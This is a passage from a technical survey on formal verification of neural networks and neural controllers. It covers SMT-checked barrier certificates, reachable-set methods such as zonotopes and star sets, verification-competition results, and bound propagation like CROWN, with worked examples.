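The usual remedy is to find a barrier with a margin. If L_f b(x) is greater than δ at every state where |b(x)| ≤ δ, the weakened version of the strict boundary query has no solution, and dReal must return "unsat". Researchers therefore train the network to satisfy stricter conditions than safety requires.

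A query must leave out states where a margin is impossible. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) use a barrier b(x) = ℓ − W(x), where W is quadratic and ℓ is constant. They ask dReal to prove that L_f b(x) > 10^(−6) at every state that is neither initial nor unsafe. The set where b ≥ 0 is an ellipse, and W has its minimum inside it. The gradient is zero there, so a query that covered that point would always find a violation. Leaving out the initial set is safe because it lies inside the ellipse and the barrier condition applies only to the edge.

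Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, describe a similar step in their tool Fossil 2.0, which searches for Lyapunov functions as well as barriers. A Lyapunov function proves that trajectories converge to an equilibrium. The function and its rate of change are both zero at the equilibrium, so when dReal is the verifier, Fossil 2.0 excludes a very small region around that point, and the proof does not cover that region. With Z3, the tool does not need to exclude it.

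### Z3's algebraic method

Z3's method for polynomials uses the fact that a polynomial can change sign only at a root. With one variable, the roots of all the polynomials in a formula divide the line into finitely many points and intervals, so testing each root and one value from each interval decides the formula. With several variables, the method computes further polynomials in fewer variables, whose roots mark where the pattern of the original roots changes.

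The Darboux polynomial shows why this can succeed where dReal gives a false alarm. At x1 = 1, b is 12·x2² − 3, with roots at x2 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5. L_f b is zero at both, so there is no violation on this line. For other values of x1, the roots are

x2 = ±√((8·x1² − 10·x1 + 5)/12).

The expression under the root is positive for every x1, so the two roots never meet or disappear, and neither crosses x2 = 0. The pattern at x1 = 1 therefore holds for every x1, and this one sample is enough to decide the query over the whole plane.

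Z3 assigns values to variables one at a time and, after a contradiction, uses algebra to exclude a whole region around the failed value, so it does not have to compute every region in advance. In the worst case, the number of regions still grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Because Z3 uses exact arithmetic, its running time also depends on the form of the coefficients. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, gave Z3 five polynomial barriers from a sum-of-squares program. Z3 proved one, refuted one and ran out of time on three. They attribute the timeouts to coefficients with many decimal digits and very different sizes. Fossil 2.0 rounds a network's coefficients before it calls the solver, so the proof applies to the rounded network.

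### Activations that suit the solver

The choice of activation function determines which solver can read a neural barrier. ReLU has no gradient at its kinks, and tanh rules out Z3 because it is not a polynomial. In 2020 Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, proposed a smooth function that stays close to ReLU, called Bent-ReLU:

a(p) = p/2 + √(p²/4 + 0.0001).

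In the diamond network, this replaces |x1| with √(x1² + 0.0004) and likewise for x2, which rounds off the corners. Near the top, at about (0, 0.98), the gradient now exists, L_g b is zero and L_f b is about −4.9. The criterion for unlimited inputs therefore finds the violation it had missed at the sharp corner.

Polynomial constraints can describe Bent-ReLU exactly. For input p, the value a satisfies (a − p/2)² = p²/4 + 0.0001 and a > 0, and the slope a′ satisfies (a′ − 1/2)(a − p/2) = p/4. But each neuron then adds two variables, so a barrier with 10 neurons and two state variables gives a problem with 22 variables. Zhao and colleagues considered this too much computation for the full query, so they enclosed a between straight lines on two, four or six pieces, and a′ on six pieces. They proved the enclosures correct with exact algebra and sent the resulting formula to iSAT3.

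Peruffo and colleagues instead used polynomial activations in most of their networks. Some neurons in a layer output their input p, others p², and others p³. The whole network is then a polynomial, which both Z3 and dReal accept. Stacking such layers raises the degree quickly (two cubic layers give degree 9), so they alternated polynomial layers with linear ones.

### The counterexample loop

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) combines training and verification. In the version of Peruffo and colleagues, which Fossil and then Fossil 2.0 developed further, one round goes as follows:

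1. The learner trains a network on a finite set of sampled states.
2. A translator writes b and L_f b as formulas.
3. The solver checks the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets.
4. If both hold, the solver checks the boundary condition.
5. If the solver finds a violating state, the program scatters points around it and moves them in the direction that makes the violation worse. It adds them to the samples and starts the next round.

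The boundary check comes last because it is the slowest. Its formula contains the longest expression, and its solutions must lie on a thin surface. If this check times out, the solver searches for violations in the wider belt |b(x)| < 0.05 instead. If it finds none, this proves a stronger condition than the original one. A violation in the belt may be a false alarm, but the learner can still train on it, which tends to produce a barrier with more margin.

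The boundary is also a problem for the learner. A random sample almost never satisfies b(x) = 0, so the loss function covers samples in a belt around the boundary. Peruffo and colleagues found that training could lower this loss by narrowing the belt until it contained no samples, so they changed the loss to reward samples inside the belt that satisfy the condition. Zhao and colleagues instead limited the steepness of b, which kept the belt from becoming narrow enough to fit between the points of their sampling grid.

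If the loop ends with "unsat", the certificate is valid, but if it does not end, we cannot conclude whether the system is safe. Edwards and co-authors point out that with dReal the loop may run forever even when the current candidate is valid, because each false alarm triggers another round of learning.

The exact form of the query also matters. Peruffo and colleagues use the non-strict boundary condition and do not check the gradient, so the counterexample b(x) = x³ would pass their boundary query. They train for a positive margin, which makes such a case unlikely, but the solver's answer alone does not exclude it. Fossil 2.0 uses the strict condition, which excludes it.

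### Networks as controllers

Tuncali and co-authors use a similar loop, although their barrier is not a network. They study a car that steers along a straight path, with the distance and angle from the path as the two state variables. The controller is a network with one hidden layer of tanh-type neurons. Simulated trajectories provide linear constraints on the coefficients of W, and a linear program finds coefficients that satisfy them. When dReal returns a counterexample, a simulation from that state adds more constraints.

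The proof applies to the controller as dReal interprets it. Tuncali and co-authors note that dReal may interpret the exponential function and the weights slightly differently from MATLAB, which they used for simulations. They assume that the deployed controller matches dReal's version.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) jointly train a controller network with 5 ReLU neurons and a barrier network with 10 Bent-ReLU neurons. One loss function covers the barrier conditions for the closed loop, so training can change either network to fix a violation. iSAT3 checks the pair after training. If the check fails, training resumes from the existing weights with larger margins, without using counterexamples.

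A larger margin on L_f b does not always help, because iSAT3 works with an approximate gradient. The Lie derivative equals ‖∇b‖·‖f‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the direction of motion. Suppose ‖∇b‖ = 1, ‖f‖ = 100 and cos θ = 0.01. Then L_f b is 1, but an error of 0.02 in the gradient along the direction of motion changes it by 2 and can reverse its sign. For both of their three-dimensional systems, Zhao and colleagues therefore add a loss term that penalizes too small a margin on cos θ.

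A verified controller can still perform poorly. The first verified controller for the car kept it within the permitted distance of 5 from the path but let it settle far from the path. Adding loss terms for stability corrected this.

### Measured run times

The times below cover verification only. For the car with a quadratic barrier, they are averages for a single query on the Lie derivative.

| Work | System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Solver | Time |
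|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuncali and colleagues | Car | 2 | 10 (controller) | dReal | 4 s |
| Tuncali and colleagues | Car | 2 | 300 (controller) | dReal | 380 s |
| Tuncali and colleagues | Car | 2 | 1,000 (controller) | dReal | 50 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | Darboux | 2 | 10 (barrier) | iSAT3 | 21 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 10 (barrier) | iSAT3 | 1,003 s |
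| Zhao and colleagues | Car | 2 | 10 (barrier), 5 (controller) | iSAT3 | 8 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | Bicycle | 3 | 10 (barrier), 5 (controller) | iSAT3 | 1,345 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | Polynomial test system | 3 | 10 (barrier), 5 (controller) | iSAT3 | 6,071 s |
| Peruffo and colleagues | Darboux | 2 | 30 (barrier) | dReal | 0.04 s |
| Peruffo and colleagues | Linear test system | 8 | 2 (barrier) | Z3 | 75 s |

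On the Darboux benchmark, Peruffo and co-authors verified their barrier about 500 times faster than Zhao and co-authors had verified theirs, and on a weaker computer. The speedup more likely comes from a simpler formula than from the loop, to which they attribute it. The loop ended after one round on this benchmark, so it never used a counterexample. Their network has three layers of 10 neurons, and only the middle layer is nonlinear, with powers up to 3. Multiplied out, the network is a cubic polynomial in two variables, which has at most ten terms. Zhao and co-authors' barrier has fewer neurons but gives the solver a harder expression.

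The benchmark also shows that an SMT solver can work with a lower-degree polynomial when it checks the condition only on the boundary. Zhao and colleagues first tried a polynomial of degree 8 with a convex condition that must also hold away from the boundary, and found no certificate. A cubic is enough when the condition applies only where b(x) = 0.

The eight-dimensional result is weaker than it looks because the barrier and the dynamics are both linear. The network's two neurons are linear, so the barrier is a flat surface that divides the state space in two, and L_f b is a linear function of the state. Even so, total verification time rose from 0.17 seconds with four state variables to 1.3 seconds with six and 75 seconds with eight.

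Fossil 2.0 reports similar verification times for tanh barriers with 15 neurons. Edwards and co-authors ran each benchmark ten times with different random seeds. With two state variables, every run succeeded, and verification took about half a second on average. With three state variables and a neural controller, nine runs succeeded, and verification took about 9 seconds. On an eight-dimensional system with a linear barrier, seven runs succeeded. For a barrier with two layers of 10 sigmoid neurons, Fossil 2.0 raised the success rate from the first version's 50% to 100% and cut the average time for training and verification from 102 to 14 seconds.

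### Barriers for partly unknown dynamics

An SMT query needs a formula for the dynamics. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives one from a single recorded trajectory. The paper studies discrete-time systems of the form x⁺ = A·D(x), where x⁺ is the next state, D(x) is a known list of N terms, such as x1 and x1·x2, and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients.

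Evaluating the list D at each recorded state gives a matrix D_0, and the states that follow form a matrix X_1, so X_1 = A·D_0. If D_0 has full row rank, which requires at least N samples, some matrix Q satisfies D_0·Q = I. Then A = X_1·Q, and the solver can use x⁺ = X_1·Q·D(x) as its model. This model is exact if the data contain no noise and the list includes every term in the true dynamics. If a term is missing, the certificate may be wrong.

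The work also relaxes the barrier conditions. An ordinary discrete-time barrier may not decrease at any step. A k-inductive barrier may decrease temporarily, under four conditions with a small positive constant ε:

- b(x) ≥ 0 on the initial set
- b(x) < −(k − 1)ε on the unsafe set
- one step lowers b by at most ε, wherever b(x) ≥ −(k − 1)ε
- after k steps b is at least as large as before, wherever b(x) ≥ 0

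If b ≥ 0 initially, the last condition guarantees that b ≥ 0 again after every k steps. Each of the at most k − 1 steps in between lowers b by at most ε, so b never falls below −(k − 1)ε and the state never becomes unsafe. Because time is discrete, these conditions compare values of b and do not involve its gradient.

Wooding and colleagues claim that designing barriers with neural networks scales better, although the networks alone give no guarantee. They also argue that an SMT solver can check a finished candidate with less computation than it needs to search for a barrier directly. The check can still be hard because the k-step condition applies the dynamics k times in succession. With quadratic dynamics and k = 3, this produces a polynomial of degree 8, to which the network is then applied.

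### Why the cost grows with neurons and dimensions

Adding neurons makes the formula longer. For a barrier with one hidden layer of h neurons and output weights v_j,

L_f b(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · Σ_j v_j · σ′(p_j) · W_ji.

With n state variables, this has n·h products, so evaluating it on one box takes time roughly proportional to the number of neurons, which would be manageable on its own.

More seriously, the bounds become looser. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and then adds the worst cases, even if they cannot occur at the same state. This is how the simple bounds failed on the second diamond query. More neurons and larger weights usually increase this error. The error shrinks with the box, so the solver splits the box further to reduce it.

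The number of boxes this takes depends heavily on the number of state variables. Suppose the solver needs 100 boxes along each axis to make the bounds tight enough. It can quickly discard boxes that the boundary does not cross. Because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space, that leaves on the order of 100 boxes with two state variables, 10,000 with three and 10 billion with six. If a larger network doubles the number of boxes needed along each axis, the total doubles with two state variables and rises 32-fold with six. A wider margin reduces the number of boxes, because looser bounds are then good enough.

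This rough model fits the measurements. dReal could check a controller with 1,000 neurons because the car has only two state variables, while iSAT3 needed more than 20 minutes for much smaller networks when there were three state variables. But network size alone does not predict the solving time, since the 300-neuron controller took longer than the 1,000-neuron one. Tuncali and co-authors attribute such cases to dReal's heuristics for choosing splits, which sometimes perform badly.

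Z3 avoids interval bounds, but the computation it needs grows with the degree of the polynomials and, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Edwards and colleagues conclude that every method that relies on nonlinear SMT solving scales poorly with dimension. They suggest that Marabou, for ReLU networks, and methods that propagate interval bounds through the network could replace the solver.

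## Output reachable sets and closed-loop reachability

An SMT solver searches for a single input that violates a property, whereas a reachable-set method computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from a given input set. If this set contains no forbidden output, the property holds. For a controlled system, the method encloses every state that the system can reach from its initial set within a given time, and checks that the enclosure contains no unsafe state.

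### Covering the input set with cells

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, turn runs on sample inputs into a proof by bounding how far the output can move between them. Take a cell with centre c and radius δ, so that each input differs from its value at c by at most δ. The maximum sensitivity is the most that any output can change within the cell. They bound it layer by layer:

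1. For a neuron with weights w_j, the pre-activation lies within δ·Σ|w_j| of its value at the centre.
2. The activation function never decreases, so the neuron's extreme outputs occur at the two ends of this range. The method takes the larger deviation from the output at the centre.
3. The largest deviation among the layer's neurons becomes the radius for the next layer.

The final radius gives a box around the network's output at c, and this box contains every output from the cell. A grid of cells covers the input set, so the union of their boxes encloses the output reachable set.

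In the diamond network b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, the hidden layer keeps an input cell's radius at δ, and the output layer, with four weights of −1, raises it to 4δ, although the output can change by at most 2δ. On the rectangle [−0.5, 0.5] × [0.5, 1], the exact output range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed range is [−1, 1] with two cells of radius 0.25, [−0.6, 0.6] with 50 cells of radius 0.05, and [−0.51, 0.51] with 5,000 cells of radius 0.005.

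*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) classifies the method as interval arithmetic, but ordinary interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron instead of one radius per layer. With separate ranges, two cells would be enough to get the exact answer in the diamond example, because the sign of x1 does not change within either cell, so either neuron 1 or neuron 2 stays at zero.

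Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the position of the end of a robot arm from its two joint angles. They trained it on a narrow range of angles and wanted to prove that its predictions stay in a safe region over a wider range. With a radius of 0.05, the method could not determine whether they did. The researchers found no violation in another 5,000 random runs, and then proved safety using a radius of 0.02.

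In another example with two inputs, processing 1,600 cells took a quarter of a second, but the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Later methods use fewer sets with more flexible shapes. The matrix in each layer's affine step can turn a box into a slanted shape that no box fits closely. Polyhedra fit exactly, and *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) shows that a ReLU network turns a union of polyhedra into another union of polyhedra. However, computing with polyhedra is slow, partly because the algorithm repeatedly converts between a list of inequalities and a list of corners.

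A **zonotope** is the set of points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of β, called a factor, ranges over [−1, 1]. The affine step is exact, since it only changes c to Wc + r and G to WG. Error enters at each unstable neuron, whose pre-activation p ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. The method encloses the graph of ReLU between two parallel lines:

z = λp + μ + μβ′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

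The new factor β′ represents the approximation error. The true error depends on p, but the method lets β′ vary independently.

For the diamond on the same square, x1 = 0.5·β1 and x2 = 0.75 + 0.25·β2. Neurons 1 and 2 are unstable, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.125, so

z1 = 0.25·β1 + 0.125 + 0.125·β3
z2 = −0.25·β1 + 0.125 + 0.125·β4
z3 = 0.75 + 0.25·β2 and z4 = 0
y = 1 − z1 − z2 − z3 − z4 = −0.25·β2 − 0.125·β3 − 0.125·β4.

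A single set therefore gives the exact output range, [−0.5, 0.5]. The network's symmetry helps here, as it did with the triangle bound in the Marabou example, but in general the enclosure is looser.

A **star set** has the form c + Vα, where linear constraints Cα ≤ d replace the fixed range of the factors. The affine step is again exact. At an unstable neuron, the exact method splits the star into a part with p ≥ 0, which it leaves unchanged, and a part with p ≤ 0, where it sets the neuron's coordinate to zero. In the worst case, a network with v neurons produces 2^v stars. The approximate method keeps one star and, as *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes, adds a variable for each unstable neuron. Three linear constraints confine this variable to the triangle around the ReLU graph, which is tighter than the zonotope's pair of parallel lines.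 However, finding a neuron's range may require solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope requires only a sum of absolute values.

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, compared these methods on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. For the property that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, the results were:

| Method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Total time |
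|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 3 | 0 | 28,454 s |
| ReluVal (interval bounds with input splitting) | 42 | 3 | 0 | 416 s |
| Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 s |
| Approximate star | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 s |
| Zonotope | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 s |

The polyhedron method timed out on most networks. Tran and colleagues report that the approximate star method was 547 times faster than Reluplex, but it decided only 29 networks, while Reluplex decided all 45. Among the methods that decided every network, the exact star method was about 21 times faster than Reluplex and about three times slower than ReluVal.

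NNV also has a relaxed star method. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), a parameter controls how far its result may exceed that of the approximate method.

### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Zonotopes and stars are convex, but a network can bend a convex set into a non-convex one. **Polynomial zonotopes** can follow the bend because they also allow powers and products of the factors. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, replace each neuron by a quadratic function and add an interval that covers the error. For an unstable ReLU neuron, one choice is

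g(p) = u(p − l)²/(u − l)².

When p ranges over [−0.5, 0.5], ReLU(p) lies between g(p) − 0.125 and g(p). This band is half as wide as the zonotope's. The formula works best when l and u are about equally far from zero. A polynomial zonotope represents the quadratic step exactly, so the error comes from the added interval. The description of the set also grows with each layer, and simplifying it to save time adds more error.

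A **Taylor model** consists of a polynomial in the original inputs and an interval that bounds the remainder. It suits smooth activations such as tanh, because a Taylor expansion needs derivatives. The tool POLAR instead approximates individual neurons by Bernstein polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function, differentiable or not.

### Adding the differential equation

A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its input constant in between. For each control period, a closed-loop tool does the following:

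1. It propagates the current set of states through the network to get a set of inputs.
2. It encloses every trajectory that those states and inputs can produce during the period, including the moments between readings.
3. It uses the set at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

Errors accumulate because each period starts from the previous enclosure. Suppose that dx/dt = u, the controller is u = −x, the period is 0.1 seconds and x starts in [−1, 1]. After one period the state is x + 0.1·u = 0.9·x, which lies in [−0.9, 0.9]. If the tool stores u only as the interval [−1, 1], it loses the dependence of u on x and computes [−1.1, 1.1]. After 5 seconds, the true set is about [−0.005, 0.005], but the computed set is about [−117, 117].

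Tran and colleagues point out that star sets avoid this loss for linear systems by describing states and inputs with the same variables. Approximation errors from the network and the differential equation still accumulate. Splitting the initial set reduces these errors but multiplies the computation. When the network step is computed exactly, the number of sets grows from one period to the next. Kochdumper and colleagues note that early tools merged these sets into one convex set or box, which often made the result much too large.

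The main tools differ in how they represent sets. NNV combines star sets for the network with zonotopes for nonlinear differential equations. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the differential equation. The first version of Verisig translated each sigmoid or tanh neuron into an extra state variable of the dynamical system, which made the system very large. Verisig 2.0 uses Taylor models instead. Sherlock and ReachNN* replace the whole controller with a polynomial and an error bound. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to guide the computation for closed loops.

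Tran and colleagues used NNV to check a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, which they had trained on a linear model of the cars. In the test, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the distance must stay safe for 5 seconds. NNV proved this for the linear model when the car ahead started at 29 to 30 m/s. When the model included a small friction term, the same case was unsafe.

### A few seconds or all time

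A reachable-set proof covers one initial set and one time horizon. The cruise-control proof, for example, covers only the first five seconds. A longer horizon needs more periods, each of which can enlarge the set. A barrier certificate has no time limit and applies to every starting state where b(x) ≥ 0, as long as the trajectory stays in the region where the verifier checked the condition.

Reachability analysis can sometimes give a result that holds for all time. If the set at the end of a control period lies inside the initial set, the same argument applies to every later period. In the example above, [−0.9, 0.9] lies inside [−1, 1], so the state never leaves [−1, 1], which is therefore an invariant set. This works only if the enclosures are tight and the initial set has a suitable shape.

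Barrier certificates are often proved for the closed loop dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)k(x), in which the input changes continuously with the state. Most reachability tools instead model a digital controller, which holds the input constant between state readings. A barrier proof for the continuous loop does not automatically apply to a digital controller.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, including cars, pendulums, aircraft and a spacecraft, with time horizons from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Some benchmarks have several controllers or initial conditions, which gives 23 cases in total. CORA attempted all 23.

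| Tool | Network | Differential equation | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Intervals or polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The count for immrax follows the results table in the competition report. The table lists the "attitude control" case as refuted, but according to the report's text, immrax verified it. All tools that tried the aircraft collision benchmark simplified it by fixing how the pilot chooses among the permitted accelerations.

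The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA verified a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also verified it, but divided the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to a hundredth of its width in each of the six dimensions where it has nonzero width.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although it has only four state variables. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear requirement, but the initial set also leaves little margin. In the initial states nearest the target, the spacecraft's highest speed is 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities. CORA's enclosure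 grew rapidly over time, even though simulated trajectories looked stable.

The cart-pole benchmark, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has 500 control periods in 10 seconds. Only CORA verified it, after reducing the initial set to 40% of its width in each direction, which left less than 3% of the original volume.

How a controller was trained can affect verification time more than the choice of tool does. The navigation benchmark includes two networks of the same size, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

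The pendulum benchmark shows that the result can depend on how often the controller is assumed to update its input. The other three tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. immrax assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption a simulated pendulum misses the deadline.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which had the same number of benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues reused those benchmarks and the same hardware, and essentially the same cases were proved, refuted or left undecided. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time for one double-pendulum case falling from 40 to 14 minutes. The networks remain small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

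### The barrier condition needs matching states

An output reachable set is enough to check the two sign conditions on a neural barrier b, but checking the boundary condition requires the values of b and its Lie derivative at the same state.

The diamond shows what happens without this link. Take the system

dx1/dt = −x1, dx2/dt = 0.8 − x2.

Every trajectory moves in a straight line towards (0, 0.8), which lies inside the diamond, so the diamond is invariant. On the square [−0.5, 0.5] × [0.5, 1], the Lie derivative wherever the gradient exists is

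L_f b(x) = |x1| + x2 − 0.8 = 0.2 − b(x).

L_f b equals 0.2 on the boundary, so the condition holds with a margin. But taken separately, the ranges are [−0.5, 0.5] for b and [−0.3, 0.7] for L_f b, which allow a state with b = 0 and L_f b = −0.3, although no such state exists. Computing the two ranges exactly does not help, because they don't show which values occur together.

The other representations keep some or all of the link between the state and b. The table shows what each one allows at a state with x1 ≥ 0 and at the example state (0.4, 0.9), where b is −0.3.

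| Representation | Possible values of b at (x1, x2) | At (0.4, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Zonotope | 0.5 − x2 to 1 − x2 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| Approximate star | 0.5 − x2 to 1 − x2 − x1 | −0.4 to −0.3 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.75 − x2 − x1² to 1 − x2 − x1² | −0.31 to −0.06 |
| Exact star | 1 − x2 − x1 | −0.3 |

The interval and the zonotope cannot rule out that (0.4, 0.9) lies on the boundary, but the other three can. The zonotope lost its link to x1 because β1 cancelled and independent error factors replaced it. A Taylor model of a smooth barrier keeps this link as a polynomial zonotope does, through a polynomial in the state variables.

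The condition depends on the gradient of b as well as on the link between the state and b, but the network does not output the gradient. In an exact star, the gradient is constant and can be computed directly, because each neuron is either active or inactive throughout the star. For the star with x1 ≥ 0, minimising x1 + x2 − 0.8 subject to x1 + x2 = 1 is a linear program with minimum 0.2. An approximate method needs a second computation to bound the gradient.

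### Training a barrier with sets

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, include this second computation in the training itself. Their loss function uses bounds over whole sets of states instead of values at sampled states. Once the loss reaches zero, the network satisfies all three barrier conditions, in the version with a strict boundary condition, and no separate verifier is necessary. Each training step does the following:

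1. It propagates the initial and unsafe sets through the network as zonotopes and penalises any part of the output enclosures that has the wrong sign.
2. It divides the state space into pieces, discards those where b cannot be zero, and shrinks the others.
3. For each remaining piece, it encloses the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the network with sets in place of numbers. It then encloses the dynamics and multiplies the two enclosures.
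4. It penalises every piece where the Lie derivative might not be positive, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty.

The second step uses the factors that a zonotope's input and output share. For the diamond on the full square, the output −0.25·β2 − 0.125·β3 − 0.125·β4 can be zero for every value of β2, so the piece does not shrink. After a cut at x1 = 0, the right half has x1 = 0.25 + 0.25·β1, and the output becomes −0.25·(β1 + β2). This output is zero only when β1 + β2 = 0, which is exactly the boundary line.

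In the third step, the experiments bound nonlinear dynamics by interval arithmetic, so the method relies on small pieces to keep the bounds tight.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, starting from ten random networks for each benchmark. Every run produced a valid certificate. Fossil 2.0 succeeded in all ten runs on ten of the benchmarks and in seven to nine runs on the other three. Set-based training was faster on nine of the 13, although Fossil ran on a faster computer.

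These results say less about neural barriers than they first suggest. In eight of the benchmarks, including all those with more than three state variables, the network was a single linear layer, which removes most of the difficulty, as in the eight-dimensional test of Peruffo and colleagues. Only five benchmarks used a network with hidden layers:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Set-based training | Fossil 2.0 |
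|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Barriers | 2 | 10 | 0.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 8 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s |
| Polynomial | 2 | 8 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 8 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 10, in two layers | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |

Fossil was faster on three of these five, and on the last by a factor of almost 200.

Another experiment tested different networks on a linear system with four state variables. A network with a single linear layer succeeded in every run and took about a second. With one hidden layer of eight neurons, between 40% and 90% of runs succeeded, depending on how finely the method divided the state space, and the average time rose to between 47 and 362 seconds.

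Kranzlmüller and colleagues prove that one training step takes time polynomial in the size of the network and proportional to the number of pieces. But cutting each of n dimensions into s parts gives s^n pieces, the same growth that limits a grid of cells. For three of the four largest systems, with six, eight and nine state variables, they cut four parts along only two dimensions. That was enough for a flat boundary with a constant gradient, but a curved boundary in six or more dimensions would probably need cuts along most dimensions.

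## Verifiers of input-output relations: bound propagation and branch and bound

Most verifiers built for neural networks since Reluplex prove input-output relations of the form "for every input x in a box, the output y satisfies the linear constraint c·y ≥ d." Adding a final linear layer that computes c·y − d reduces this to showing that a single number is never negative. The verifier computes a lower bound on that number over the whole box. If the bound is nonnegative, the property holds. If the bound is negative, the property may still hold because the bound may be loose, so the verifier searches for a violating input or tightens the bound.

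The diamond network b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2| on the box [−0.5, 0.5] × [0.5, 1] shows how tight the different bounds are. The exact output range there is [−0.5, 0.5].

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the input to the output. It bounds a pre-activation from the bounds of the incoming values, as Reluplex does for a tableau row. Since ReLU never decreases, a pre-activation between l and u gives an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u). For the diamond:

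- z1 and z2 lie in [0, 0.5]
- z3 lies in [0.5, 1]
- z4 is 0
- y lies between 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is too low by 0.5. The calculation for the lower bound uses z1 = z2 = 0.5, which would require x1 to be 0.5 and −0.5 at once. Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, but errors like this one accumulate from layer to layer.

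### The triangle relaxation

Errors enter at unstable neurons. The triangle from the Marabou example encloses each of them with three linear inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ p, z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron is tighter. The gap between the top edge and the graph is largest at p = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the gap there is 0.25.

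Replacing every unstable ReLU with these inequalities turns minimising the output into a linear program. On the diamond, the program's minimum is −0.5, which is exact. But general linear programming is slow for large networks, and a verifier may have to solve two programs per hidden neuron just to find good values of l and u.

### Backward linear bounds: CROWN

CROWN gets a bound from the same triangles without calling a linear programming solver. It keeps only one lower line per neuron, z ≥ αp, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find a lower bound on the output, it works backwards:

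1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each z by a line in p. Use the lower line if the coefficient of z is positive and the upper line if it is negative. For stable neurons, z = p or z = 0 exactly.
3. Replace each p by its formula in terms of the previous layer, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box, by choosing for each input the end of its interval that gives the smaller value.

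In the diamond, all four coefficients are −1, so the lower bound on y uses the upper lines z1 ≤ 0.5·p1 + 0.25 and z2 ≤ 0.5·p2 + 0.25. Neurons 3 and 4 are stable, with z3 = p3 and z4 = 0. This gives

y ≥ 1 − (0.5·p1 + 0.25) − (0.5·p2 + 0.25) − p3 = 0.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x1 − x2 = 0.5 − x2.

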